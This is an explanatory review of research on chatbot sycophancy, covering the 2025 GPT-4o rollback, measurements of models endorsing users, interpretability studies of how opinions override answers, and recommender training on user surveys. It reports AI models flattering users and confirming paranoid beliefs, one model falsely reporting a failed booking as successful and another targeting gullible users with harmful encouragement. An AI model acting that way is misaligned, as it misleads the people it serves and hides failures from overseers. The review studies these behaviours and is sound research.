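In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it became noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. On Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions in response, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

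OpenAI trains such updates on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter account, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account shows how much each change contributed.

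User approval misled OpenAI again when it decided whether to release the update. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive reactions, and later called that decision wrong. It has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and block a release over such problems even when users seem happy.

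### How often chatbots take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measures how readily eleven models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and several open models, endorse what people have done or plan to do. Averaged over three collections of messages, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

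The first collection contained 3,027 requests for personal advice. Human advisers endorsed the action in 39% of replies, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models still sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The third contained 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed 47% of these.

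These percentages appear to be percentage-point differences, because the forum's endorsement rate was 0% by design and no relative increase from zero could produce 51%. The rates leave out replies that neither affirmed nor rejected the action, so a model that usually stayed neutral could still have a high score.

Newer models do well on the older kind of test, which checks whether a model gives in to a user's factual mistake. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 nano gave in 0% of the time on nearly all such tests. The samples were small, and the paper concludes that the tests have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between models.

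On open-ended decisions, chatbots still tend to favour the option the user is leaning towards. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) wrote 60 opening messages about economic choices, such as how much money to share with a stranger, with two messages leaning opposite ways for each choice. They sent these to 102 models from 17 companies and compared the replies with those of their own chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. In its first replies, their chatbot was 23 percentage points more likely to mention an argument when the argument supported the user's leaning. The average model was about as sycophantic as their chatbot, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

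Sycophancy scores may also depend on whether researchers use a model through its chat window or its programming interface. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both ways with the same prompts, and the results differed. Most researchers use the programming interface while the public uses the chat window, so published rates may not match what ordinary users experience.

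### Flattery and willingness to apologise

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans on how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where most people would think they were in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Everyone then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table compares people who received sycophantic replies with those who received critical ones.

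| | First imagined conflict | Second imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Half of the participants who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault in their letters to the other person, compared with three quarters of the rest. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

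Yet participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot 6% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. A developer who trained a chatbot on these ratings would reward replies that left people less willing to reconcile.

Every participant received either endorsement or disapproval, so the experiments can't show how much of the difference came from each. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often took these as approval. The experiments also measured participants' intentions straight after the conversation, not what they did later. Nobody had judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may not have been at fault.

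But people don't always prefer the more sycophantic chatbot. In an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, about 1,500 Americans made economic choices either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident about their first inclination. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, and people found the more sycophantic one less useful and less enjoyable. There was weaker evidence that they were also less keen to use it again.

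This suggests that people like some agreement but not an unlimited amount. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared the usual amount of agreement with a larger amount. The topics also differed, and it is easier to hear that you misjudged an investment than that you treated a friend badly.

Sycophantic advice also did not make people's choices more extreme. Participants who began with opposite inclinations ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to the ordinary chatbot than they did without it. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected people to move further apart. The chatbot's arguments were one-sided, but they contained useful facts and some objections. When the chatbot was more sycophantic, people's choices converged less.

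### Ratings from real conversations

Experiments last minutes and use paid participants. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. So that nobody had to read private messages, the team used AI classifiers to find conversations that could give people false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with Claude's, or lead them to hand over important personal decisions.

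Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At this rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases. When moderate cases are included, some risk of this sort appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software.

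When Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, it was usually by confirming what they already thought, and rarely by making things up. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives or the authorities were watching them, and Claude treated ordinary coincidences as proof. The users then added to the story and asked for confirmation again.

To find out whether people liked such conversations, Sharma and colleagues looked at a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. Where there were signs of actual harm, ratings depended on the kind of harm. Users who had sent a message written by Claude and regretted it gave well below average ratings. But users who had apparently come to believe something false gave above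 average ratings, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

Users choose whether to press these buttons, so those who do may differ from those who don't. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. The pattern was much the same within each subject area, so the low average probably isn't just due to people giving a thumbs-down when Claude's code doesn't work.

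The study also tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit such behaviour from a chatbot, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. Selecting more strongly for replies it scored highly did not much change how common the risky ones were. So this preference model neither reproduced the leaning in users' ratings nor corrected for it.

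### Learning whom to manipulate

Training on approval could have worse effects if some users reward behaviour that others would reject. Williams, Carroll and colleagues explored this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

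When bad behaviour could win approval from every simulated user, the chatbot soon adopted it. In one setting, it had to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the error. It learned to report that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped making this false claim but began to talk users out of travelling.

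In another setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for users tempted by things like drugs or theft. Williams and colleagues made only some of the users approve of being encouraged to give in. The chatbot saw a short description of each user, which hinted that the approving users were gullible or depended on it too much, and that the rest were independent. Even when just 2% of users were the approving kind, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. The researchers found the same effect when the descriptions did not say that the approving users were gullible.

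The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy than before this training. Current models' scores of 0% on such tests therefore don't rule out behaviour that appears only with certain people. The simulation doesn't show that any commercial chatbot behaves this way, and real users may give subtler clues about themselves than the simulated ones did. Williams and colleagues argue that at least a small minority of real people would give such ratings.

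This chatbot must have had some information about who was susceptible, because its replies to the same request changed with the description of the user. A susceptible user here is just one who will approve of being encouraged to do something harmful. The chatbot could detect this without any information about the harm, which did not affect its reward. The same replies would have earned the same ratings if the drug had been harmless.

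The chatbot probably also had information about users' interests, but it didn't get that information from these ratings. Before this training, it had given almost everybody sensible advice, and it still did so for the other 98%. It may still have represented what was good for people and stopped acting on it for a few of them, but we would expect the same behaviour if it had simply learned which reply each kind of user likes.

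Williams and colleagues also had the trained model write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. Training may have distorted the model's understanding of users' interests, or the reasoning may have rationalized a reply that training had already made likely. Because written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, researchers would have to examine the model's internal states to tell which explanation is right.

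### Wanting support

A defender of training on approval could reply that people are entitled to want support. Someone who has just lost their job may need encouragement more than a list of their mistakes, and a busy person may be glad to let a chatbot write a difficult message. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference isn't bad in itself. Patients defer to doctors, and some adults willingly let another person take the lead. A thumbs-up is some evidence that a reply gave the person what they wanted, and on a desire theory of well-being, getting what they want is good for them.

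This is a good reason not to treat all agreement as a fault. It is less convincing for the people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, who often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Many of them apparently wanted an impartial opinion and thought they had got one. Their approval depended on a mistake, so it is weak evidence of what they would want if they were informed. Those who saw the chatbot as more objective were also more affected by its flattery.

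People who know that a chatbot tends to side with them may be able to allow for it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, advice narrowed the differences between people's choices more among those who used AI at least weekly, perhaps because they had learned to discount its agreement. But in the experiments on conflicts, telling people that a reply came from an AI didn't help. They trusted it less than a reply they believed a person had written, but it influenced them just as much.

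A chatbot can also support someone who has quarrelled with a friend while telling them that they were in the wrong. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the chatbot's tone separately from its verdict, so that some participants received warm criticism and others cool approval. Only the verdict affected how right people thought they were and how willing they were to apologise. But participants who were criticised gave lower ratings on average, so training on ratings alone would favour a chatbot that takes the user's side.

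## Do sycophantic models know what would serve the user?

When a chatbot assures a man that the mole on his arm is harmless, it may lack the information that he should see a doctor, or it may contain that information and produce the reassuring reply anyway. Better medical training data might fix the first problem but not the second. The reply is the same in both cases, so researchers have looked inside models as they produce sycophantic replies. Most have used factual questions, because they can easily check whether a model has the better answer by asking the question without the user's opinion.

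### How an opinion changes the answer

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave three open models multiple-choice questions, mostly about science and medicine. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user named a wrong option. In one example, the model correctly answers "helium" until the user says he believes the answer is B, hydrogen. For about a third of the questions that Llama-3.1-8B could reliably answer, at least one wrong opinion changed its answer.

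Llama-3.1-8B processes text in 32 layers. At each layer it has a list of activations for every token, and components called attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's. The model's answer comes from the last token's list, so the user's opinion can affect the answer only if information about it reaches that list.

To find out where it arrives, Chen and colleagues used patching. They ran the model on the question alone and saved its activations. Then they ran it again with the opinion included and, at one chosen layer, replaced the last token's activations with the saved ones. If the correct answer came back, the replaced activations had been carrying the effect of the opinion. If nothing changed, the opinion had not yet reached the last token and would arrive at a later layer. They measured the effect as

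recovery = (D_patched − D_opinion) / (D_alone − D_opinion)

where D is how strongly the model favours the correct answer over the user's. If D is 4 for the question alone, −2 with the opinion and 1 after patching, the recovery is 3/6, or 0.5.

Recovery began to rise around layer 12. To see when the model retrieves an answer, the researchers made another version with no opinion and swapped the labels of two options, so that helium became B. Patching this version had almost no effect before layer 17 and a large effect from there on. The user's opinion therefore takes effect several layers before the model retrieves an answer, and the model then retrieves the option the user named.

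Chen and colleagues ablated particular attention heads, which means they set the heads' output to zero to see what the model could no longer do. In Llama, disabling a few heads before layer 17 removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on questions that didn't include an opinion. Disabling a single head raised accuracy under pressure by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy without pressure by at most 6. In the other two models, more heads contributed to the sycophancy.

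Mostly the same heads were involved when the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" without naming it. These heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's preferred option rather than the option itself. Moving their output into an unrelated question made the old answer only slightly more likely, while moving the output of the heads that retrieve answers had about five times the effect.

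These models had the better answer in the sense that they would have given it if the user hadn't offered an opinion. But they don't seem to have retrieved it and then hidden it, as in a lie. The effect was more like that of a leading question. When the user gave an opinion, the early heads carried little information about the correct answer, and the later heads mostly carried the user's answer.

The results were different when the user only asked "Are you sure?". Only four of the ten heads with the largest effects were the same as before. Several of the others carried the model's original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress it. This is closer to having an answer and not using it, although the model could also have copied the answer from its first reply. The finding excludes Gemma-2-9B, one of the three models, because it gave in to this question less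 than 1% of the time, too rarely for the researchers to analyse.

Chatbot training only partly explains the heads that carry the opinion. Chen and colleagues found seven of the top ten in the version of Llama trained only on text. After chatbot training, the effect of the ten strongest had more than doubled, while the heads that retrieve answers had hardly changed.

### Does the model register the mistake?

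In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) argues that sycophantic models detect the user's error. In each of twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, he ranked the attention heads by how differently they responded to true and false statements, and again by how differently they responded to users with correct and incorrect opinions. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads in one ranking were also at the top of the other.

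These heads help a model disagree with the user. When Pandey disabled them in Gemma-2-2B, it agreed with wrong opinions 81% of the time instead of 28%, but its accuracy at judging statements stayed at about 70%. He also compared two releases of the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Meta reduced sycophancy from 39% to 3.5% between them by changing only the later training, and most of the shared heads were the same in both.

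This is good evidence that models have information about the user's error while they compose a reply, but weaker evidence that they have it when they give in to the user's opinion. Pandey's measurements appear to average over all prompts with a wrong opinion, and Gemma-2-2B resisted the opinion in most of those. Chen and colleagues add that attention heads found by comparing correct with incorrect opinions probably track truth, so they may not be the heads that carry the user's opinion.

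Earlier work agrees better with Chen and colleagues. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with about 7 billion parameters each and found that the models agreed with an unsupported wrong opinion 64% of the time on average. They also estimated which answer Llama-3.1-8B favoured at each layer. The model developed a strong preference for the correct answer in the later layers when the prompt contained no opinion, but not when it contained a wrong one. Wang and colleagues could also change the model's answers by patching activations at the last layer, but swapping activations there comes close to swapping the answers themselves.

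Two replies that look alike can also differ in the model's activations. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared agreement with a user's true claim, agreement with a false one, and lavish praise. For each behaviour, they calculated a "direction", the difference between the model's average activations with and without it. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), but by layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07. The direction for praise was nearly unrelated to either throughout.

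Adding the direction for a behaviour to a model's activations makes that behaviour more common, and subtracting it makes it rarer. Steering Qwen3-30B along the direction for false agreement changed how often it agreed with false claims by an average of 17 percentage points, but changed the other behaviours by only about 1 point. A developer could therefore reduce a chatbot's agreement with false claims and leave its excessive praise of users almost unchanged.

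The separation between the two kinds of agreement fits Pandey's view that the model registers the error. But in these tests, a model that agrees with a false claim also states a falsehood, so the direction may partly represent false statements in general.

It is harder to tell from a model's answers alone what information it has. *BrokenMath* (2025) gave models false mathematical statements to prove, and they often tried. To check whether the models took the statements to be true, the researchers asked one of them, Qwen3-4B, to prove the opposite of each statement, and it tried in 97.7% of cases. This shows that the model follows the prompt, but a model with no information about which statement was true would do the same.

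### Approval or evidence?

Sycophancy might have more to do with believing people than with pleasing them. A chatbot has to accept much of what users tell it, since they often have information it lacks. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) propose in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that models treat a user's opinion as evidence and give it too much weight.

Researchers tested two of Anthropic's Claude models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Luna and Terra, on questions that each model could answer. They added a claim in favour of a wrong answer and varied its source. The models followed the claim far more often when it came from an expert or a reference work than when it came from the user. They followed it somewhat more often when it came from the user than when it came from an unremarkable third party, so a claim does have some extra influence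 when the user makes it.

The researchers then told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The models deferred to the user about equally in both cases, which is evidence against the idea that they agree to win approval in the conversation. But the researchers also told the models in both cases that only factual correctness would count, so neither version gave them a reason to please anyone. Training on approval could also have left models with a fixed habit of trusting users too much, regardless of who would see the answer.

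If sycophancy is a form of trust, reducing it may make models stubborn. In a test where half of the suggestions were correct, Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and a credible source's 98% of the time. Opus 5 did so 21% and 27% of the time. Shapira and colleagues also took two small open models and set 1,000 of each model's billions of weights to zero, using only examples of sycophancy to choose the weights. The models became less sycophantic but also less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers instead chose weights using only claims from reliable sources, about a third were the same as in the first set.

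Models do not always weigh evidence sensibly, though. When Wang and colleagues had users introduce themselves as beginners or experts, each model's rate of agreement changed by no more than 4.4 percentage points. Wording had a larger effect. Models agreed with the same claim more often when it was introduced with "I believe" than with "they believe", by 13.6% on average. However, these models were older and smaller than the ones Shapira and colleagues tested, and a user who claims to be an expert is not the same as a source with a known record.

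Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) suggest in *No Matter Who You Are* that sycophancy depends on whether the model is addressing somebody at all. They found features in the activations of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B that distinguish replies to a person from plain continuations of a text. Strengthening or weakening these features changed sycophancy in the expected direction in 112 of 120 comparisons in the chatbot versions, and in 4 of 64 in the versions trained only on text.

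Their tests included personal advice as well as facts. One set came from the Reddit forum on quarrels that Cheng and colleagues also used, and again included only posts by people who had been in the wrong. Gemma scored 0.50 for validating these people, 0.81 when the researchers strengthened one of the features, and 0.41 when they weakened it. Sun and colleagues also trained chatbots on dialogues that labelled the human speaker "John" instead of "user". These chatbots were about as sycophantic towards people with other names as towards John, so the habit was not specific to him.

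### From facts to people

Most of these experiments use models much smaller than the leading ones. Nearly all the work on internal mechanisms concerns factual questions, so the findings may not carry over to advice. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the weights behind factual sycophancy also make a model overpraise people's work or take their side in a quarrel.

Knowing a fact is also different from knowing a person's interests. A model may contain the information that some moles are dangerous but nothing about how this man copes with bad news, whether he can afford a doctor, or what he most wants to avoid. It would need some of this to advise him well, so it matters what models represent about their users.

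Yida Chen and other researchers reported in 2024 that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and social status from the activations of a Llama-2 chatbot, and took this as evidence that the chatbot builds an internal model of the user. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested how well a program could predict these attributes without a language model, by counting words and short strings of letters in the conversations. The table shows the percentage of users each method classified correctly.

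| Attribute | Probe on activations | Counts of words and letters | Guessing the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98 | 98 | 25 |
| Gender | 94 | 92 | 50 |
| Education | 96 | 97 | 33 |
| Social status | 97 | 96 | 33 |

The probes did no better than the counts. Chatbots had written the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the text contained many clues to that attribute. Garg points out that the result shows only that these probes could not establish that the model represents its user, not that it lacks such a representation.

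Stronger evidence comes from changing the information and seeing how the model responds. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters about 58,000 prompts and conversations, many of them from real users. They asked each model multiple-choice questions about thirteen attributes of the user, such as income, political views, emotional state and trust in AI. Then they compressed the model's activations into 128 numbers, chosen so that a second copy of the model, which had not seen the conversation, would give the same answers about the user when it received them.

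Editing the numbers changed what the models inferred. In Llama-3.1-8B, edits aimed at one attribute flipped 78% of the answers about it, compared with 13% for random changes of the same size. The edits were not very precise, since they also flipped an average of 37% of the answers about other attributes. In one example, changing a user's inferred income from middle to low led to cheaper travel recommendations. These models therefore have information about users that affects their replies.

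Holmov and colleagues measured what a model infers about someone, not whether those inferences are correct. Two of the thirteen attributes, emotional state and whether the user wants the truth or confirmation, are closely related to a person's interests. None is about what the user needs or what would make their life go better.

Language models may not adjust their replies to a user's mood even when they have information about it. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,001 psychological profiles of 1,667 Reddit users, each in several contexts. About 74% of the variation was between contexts for the same person, and only 26% was between people. Yet language models responded to users' stable traits and gave similar replies whatever state they were in. Preference models' scores did change with a user's state, but some models favoured the same users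 that others penalised. Training on such scores would not reliably teach a chatbot to notice how a user is feeling.

The evidence on whether models represent users' interests is therefore thin. Researchers have mostly looked for traits and moods, which are easier to label. To train a probe for interests, they would need many examples in which they already knew what was good for the person. They could start with cases where almost everybody agrees, such as the mole, but a model could handle those using general medical knowledge, without any information about the individual.

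### Reporting the truth or predicting the judge

If a model did have such information, training it to report honestly might still be difficult. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report for the non-profit Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each action it might take, and to predict well it has to keep track of what is happening in the vault.

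To find out whether the diamond is safe, the developers train an extra component, the reporter, to read the AI's activations and answer questions. They score its answers against those of people who have watched the video. Training could produce a reporter that translates what the AI has computed about the diamond, or one that predicts what a person watching the video would say.

| What happened | What the camera shows | Translating reporter | Judge-predicting reporter | Person's answer |
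|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | Diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief took it | Empty stand | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief took it and put a photograph in front of the camera | Diamond | Gone | Safe | Safe |

If the training examples include only cases that people judge correctly, like the first two, both reporters get perfect scores, so the score doesn't favour the honest one, the translator. If the examples also include cases like the third, the translator scores lower than the judge-predictor. For example, if people are fooled in 10 cases out of 1,000, the translator agrees with them 99% of the time and the judge-predictor 100%.

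Developers could try to favour the translator in other ways, for instance by preferring simple reporters, since predicting a person's judgement requires a model of that person. This might fail if the AI describes the vault in terms very unlike ours, because translating them could be even more complicated than modelling the person. The report describes a situation in which each of several such remedies might fail. Its aim is a method that works even in the worst case, so it doesn't show that ordinary training usually produces a judge-predictor.

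In the experiment with the independent grader, the models kept deferring to the user's opinion after learning that only correctness counted. A model that worked out what its judge wanted should have ignored that opinion, so the result is some evidence that today's chatbots do not adapt to their judge in this way.

Advising users raises the same problem as the vault, since a man rates a reply about his mole before he knows how the mole will develop. A chatbot that reports what is good for him scores the same as one that predicts what he will approve of when he judges correctly, and scores worse when he doesn't. Advice is harder than the vault in one way. The vault's AI needs information about the diamond to predict the video, and a reporter can translate that information. A system that only predicts people's reactions may have no information about their interests for even an honest reporter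 to translate.

### Understanding values and acting on them

Writers on AI risk have long used stories about machines that misunderstand requests. In a 2007 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a wish-granting device. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from it, and the building explodes and throws her body clear. He wanted to show how much a person would have to specify to get what they meant.

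In *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that language models have made much of this problem easier. GPT-4 will answer no if asked whether the explosion is what the person wanted. Barnett thought that it could judge ordinary outcomes about as well as most people, and that developers could use such judgements as a workable description of human values. He concluded that researchers who had expected this part of the problem to be very hard should become more optimistic about it, though he did not claim that this made AI safe.

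Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger and others replied that they had never doubted that a capable AI would understand what people want. In their view, the hard part is getting it to act on that understanding. Bensinger had made this point in his 2013 essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. Barnett answered that his claim was about judgements people can now get from a model by asking and then use, not about understanding hidden inside a machine.

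Research on sycophancy supports part of the reply. A model that can give the right answer often doesn't once the user has expressed an opinion, so a model's ability to judge well doesn't ensure that its judgement guides what it says. But giving a user's opinion too much weight is a much milder fault than not caring about people, and developers have already reduced it a lot in some models. The results provide little evidence about whether a far more capable system would act on what it knows.

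Sycophantic models also raise a difficulty for Barnett. If developers use a model's judgements as a description of human values, those judgements should not depend on who is asking. Yet the chatbots that Cheng and colleagues tested sided with half of the Reddit users the forum had judged to be at fault. Asking a model about a quarrel between strangers might avoid some of this bias, since models defer less to opinions that don't come from the user.

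Barnett's examples are also cases in which nearly everyone agrees. A chatbot would have to learn from a particular man whether he would want to hear about his mole today or after his daughter's wedding on Saturday, because no general account of human values settles that.

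## Can systems be trained on something closer to interests?

Training on thumbs-ups teaches a chatbot what the man with the mole will approve of, and training on clicks teaches a feed what he will click on. Developers could instead correct clicks for known distortions, ask some users what they thought of a video, or collect ratings only after people have seen how the advice turned out. They could also build machines that treat behaviour as uncertain evidence of what people want, or write down what a machine should aim for. All these methods rely on assumptions about how people's behaviour or answers relate to what they want, but some of these assumptions are easier to test than others.

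### Correcting for position in search results

Search engines can correct for people's tendency to click on whatever comes first. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, assume that users click only on results they have looked at, and that the chance of looking depends only on a result's position. If *p*ᵣ is the probability that a user looks at position *r*, each click there receives a weight of

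1 / *p*ᵣ

Suppose every user looks at the first search result and one in five looks at the tenth. If the first gets 30 clicks and the tenth gets 10, dividing each count by the share of users who looked gives 30 and 50, so the tenth result is probably better.

To estimate these probabilities, an engineer can swap the top result with a lower one for some users. If 40% of users click on an article at the top and 8% click on the same article in tenth place, the difference must come from its position, so users look at the tenth place a fifth as often.

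In simulations, the corrected method kept improving as it received more clicks, while a method that used clicks without correction hardly improved. Joachims and colleagues then trained both methods on 21 days of clicks from a search engine for scientific articles and compared them on live searches. The corrected method won 95 comparisons, lost 60 and tied 102. The estimates of *p*ᵣ don't have to be perfect, but setting the small ones too low can do harm, because a few stray clicks then receive very large weights.

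Results from a much larger search engine are less encouraging. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) tested the standard corrections on data from the Chinese search engine Baidu, whose users also favoured the top results. The corrections reliably improved click predictions but did not consistently produce rankings that experts judged better. The experts may have misjudged what users were looking for, and only about 13% of the searches they assessed appeared in the training data. Still, the corrections were supposed to separate useful results from merely well-placed ones, and better click predictions did not guarantee that they had done so.

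Position bias is also unusually easy to measure, because an engineer can move a search result and count the clicks. The engineer can't remove a person's craving for crisps to see what they would eat without it.

### Weighing one reaction against another

A platform that can't remove an impulse can still compare quick reactions with deliberate ones, as Kleinberg and colleagues propose. Treating clicks as a measure of people's interests is riskiest where the two differ most. Giving more weight to deliberate reactions would reduce the bias but not remove it, because deliberate reactions are biased too. Working out what somebody would do with no impulse at all requires a formula for how the bias shrinks as people deliberate more, and psychologists have seldom expressed their theories in that form.

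In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) learn the weights from data. They treat whether the user values a tweet as a hidden fact, and estimate the probability that the user does from everything the user did. To connect this hidden fact to the data, they need an anchor variable, a reaction whose meaning they think they know. On Twitter they chose the "See less often" button, and assumed that nobody presses it on a tweet they value.

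As a simplified example, suppose users receive 1,000 tweets, value half of them and press the button on 20, all among the 500 they don't want. They therefore press it on 4% of unwanted tweets. Suppose also that they watched the videos in 50 of the 1,000 tweets and pressed the button on one of those 50. At a rate of 4%, one press implies 25 unwanted tweets. The other 25 would be valued, which is the same share as among all 1,000, so watching a video would be no sign of value.

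But people have to open a tweet to watch its video, and by then they know enough to complain about it. If they press the button on 10% of the unwanted tweets they open, each press implies only 10 unwanted tweets. They must then have valued the other 40 of the 50, so someone who watches a video has an 80% chance of valuing the tweet.

Milli and colleagues ran into the same problem when they applied the method to Twitter's notifications. In a model that left out the connection between opening a tweet and complaining about it, watching a video lowered the estimated probability that the user valued the tweet from 50% to 25%, and clicking on a link lowered it to 32%. When they included the connection, the figures rose to 77% and 84%.

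The method needs several other assumptions. One is that pressing the button means the same thing whatever else the user did. To estimate how often people open tweets they don't value, Milli and colleagues also assumed that users valued half the notifications chosen by Twitter's algorithm and none of those chosen at random. They checked whether the results looked sensible, for instance whether stronger reactions indicated more value, but did not compare them with what users said. In their model, a reply implied a 93% chance that the user valued the tweet. Epstein and colleagues later found that replies on X had almost no connection with people's stated values, though someone can value a tweet they disagree with.

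The main objection is that the anchor may not reliably show what people value. Milli and colleagues rejected Twitter's "favourite" button as an anchor because people also used it to bookmark tweets or to end a conversation. A complaint is clearer evidence, but people don't complain about everything that is bad for them. The man who finishes every open bag of crisps has probably never complained about them, so someone using this method could conclude that he values them.

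### Asking a small sample of users

A platform can find out more directly whether people are glad they watched something by asking them. It can't ask about every video, but Kleinberg and colleagues point out that it can survey a small sample, learn which kinds of users and behaviour go with which answers, and apply the pattern to everyone else. For example, a pantry company might find that 50-year-olds deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, whereas 18-year-old athletes don't much mind.

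Several large platforms now train their systems on something closer to interests. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. Below some videos, the app asks whether the user is satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. It asks on about 0.5% of views, and users answer less than 2% of the time, so there is less than one answer per 10,000 views. To keep billions of clicks from outweighing these answers, the engineers trained a separate part of the model on the answers and used it to adjust the main ranking.

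In a seven-day randomised trial in two parts of the app, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and dissatisfied ones fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time rose by about 0.5%. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports larger effects from asking users how well a video matched their interests. In a trial with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

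These trials show that a platform can give people more of what they say they like without losing their attention. They don't show what happens when what people like conflicts with what holds their attention, as in the model where a feed that is harder to stop using makes sessions longer and leaves the user worse off. Li and colleagues also validated their question by showing that satisfied users engaged more than average with the same video. By that standard, a question about regret might have looked faulty because its answers conflicted with engagement.

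*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a study by Meta researchers, shows how a platform may choose which question to ask its users. It compared three survey questions, each answered by about 60,000 to 75,000 people: whether a video was worth their time, whether it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. The researchers then tested whether the answers helped to predict who would come back the next day.

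| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% |
| Plus "worth your time" | 78.0% |
| Plus match with interests | 78.2% |
| Plus intention to return | 83.0% |

Bakhshi and colleagues used people's stated intention to return in the ranking. Of the three questions, "worth your time" seems closest to asking about a person's interests, but the answers to it didn't help predict behaviour. Intention to return seems further from interests, since the man with the crisps could truthfully answer that he is very likely to come back for more.

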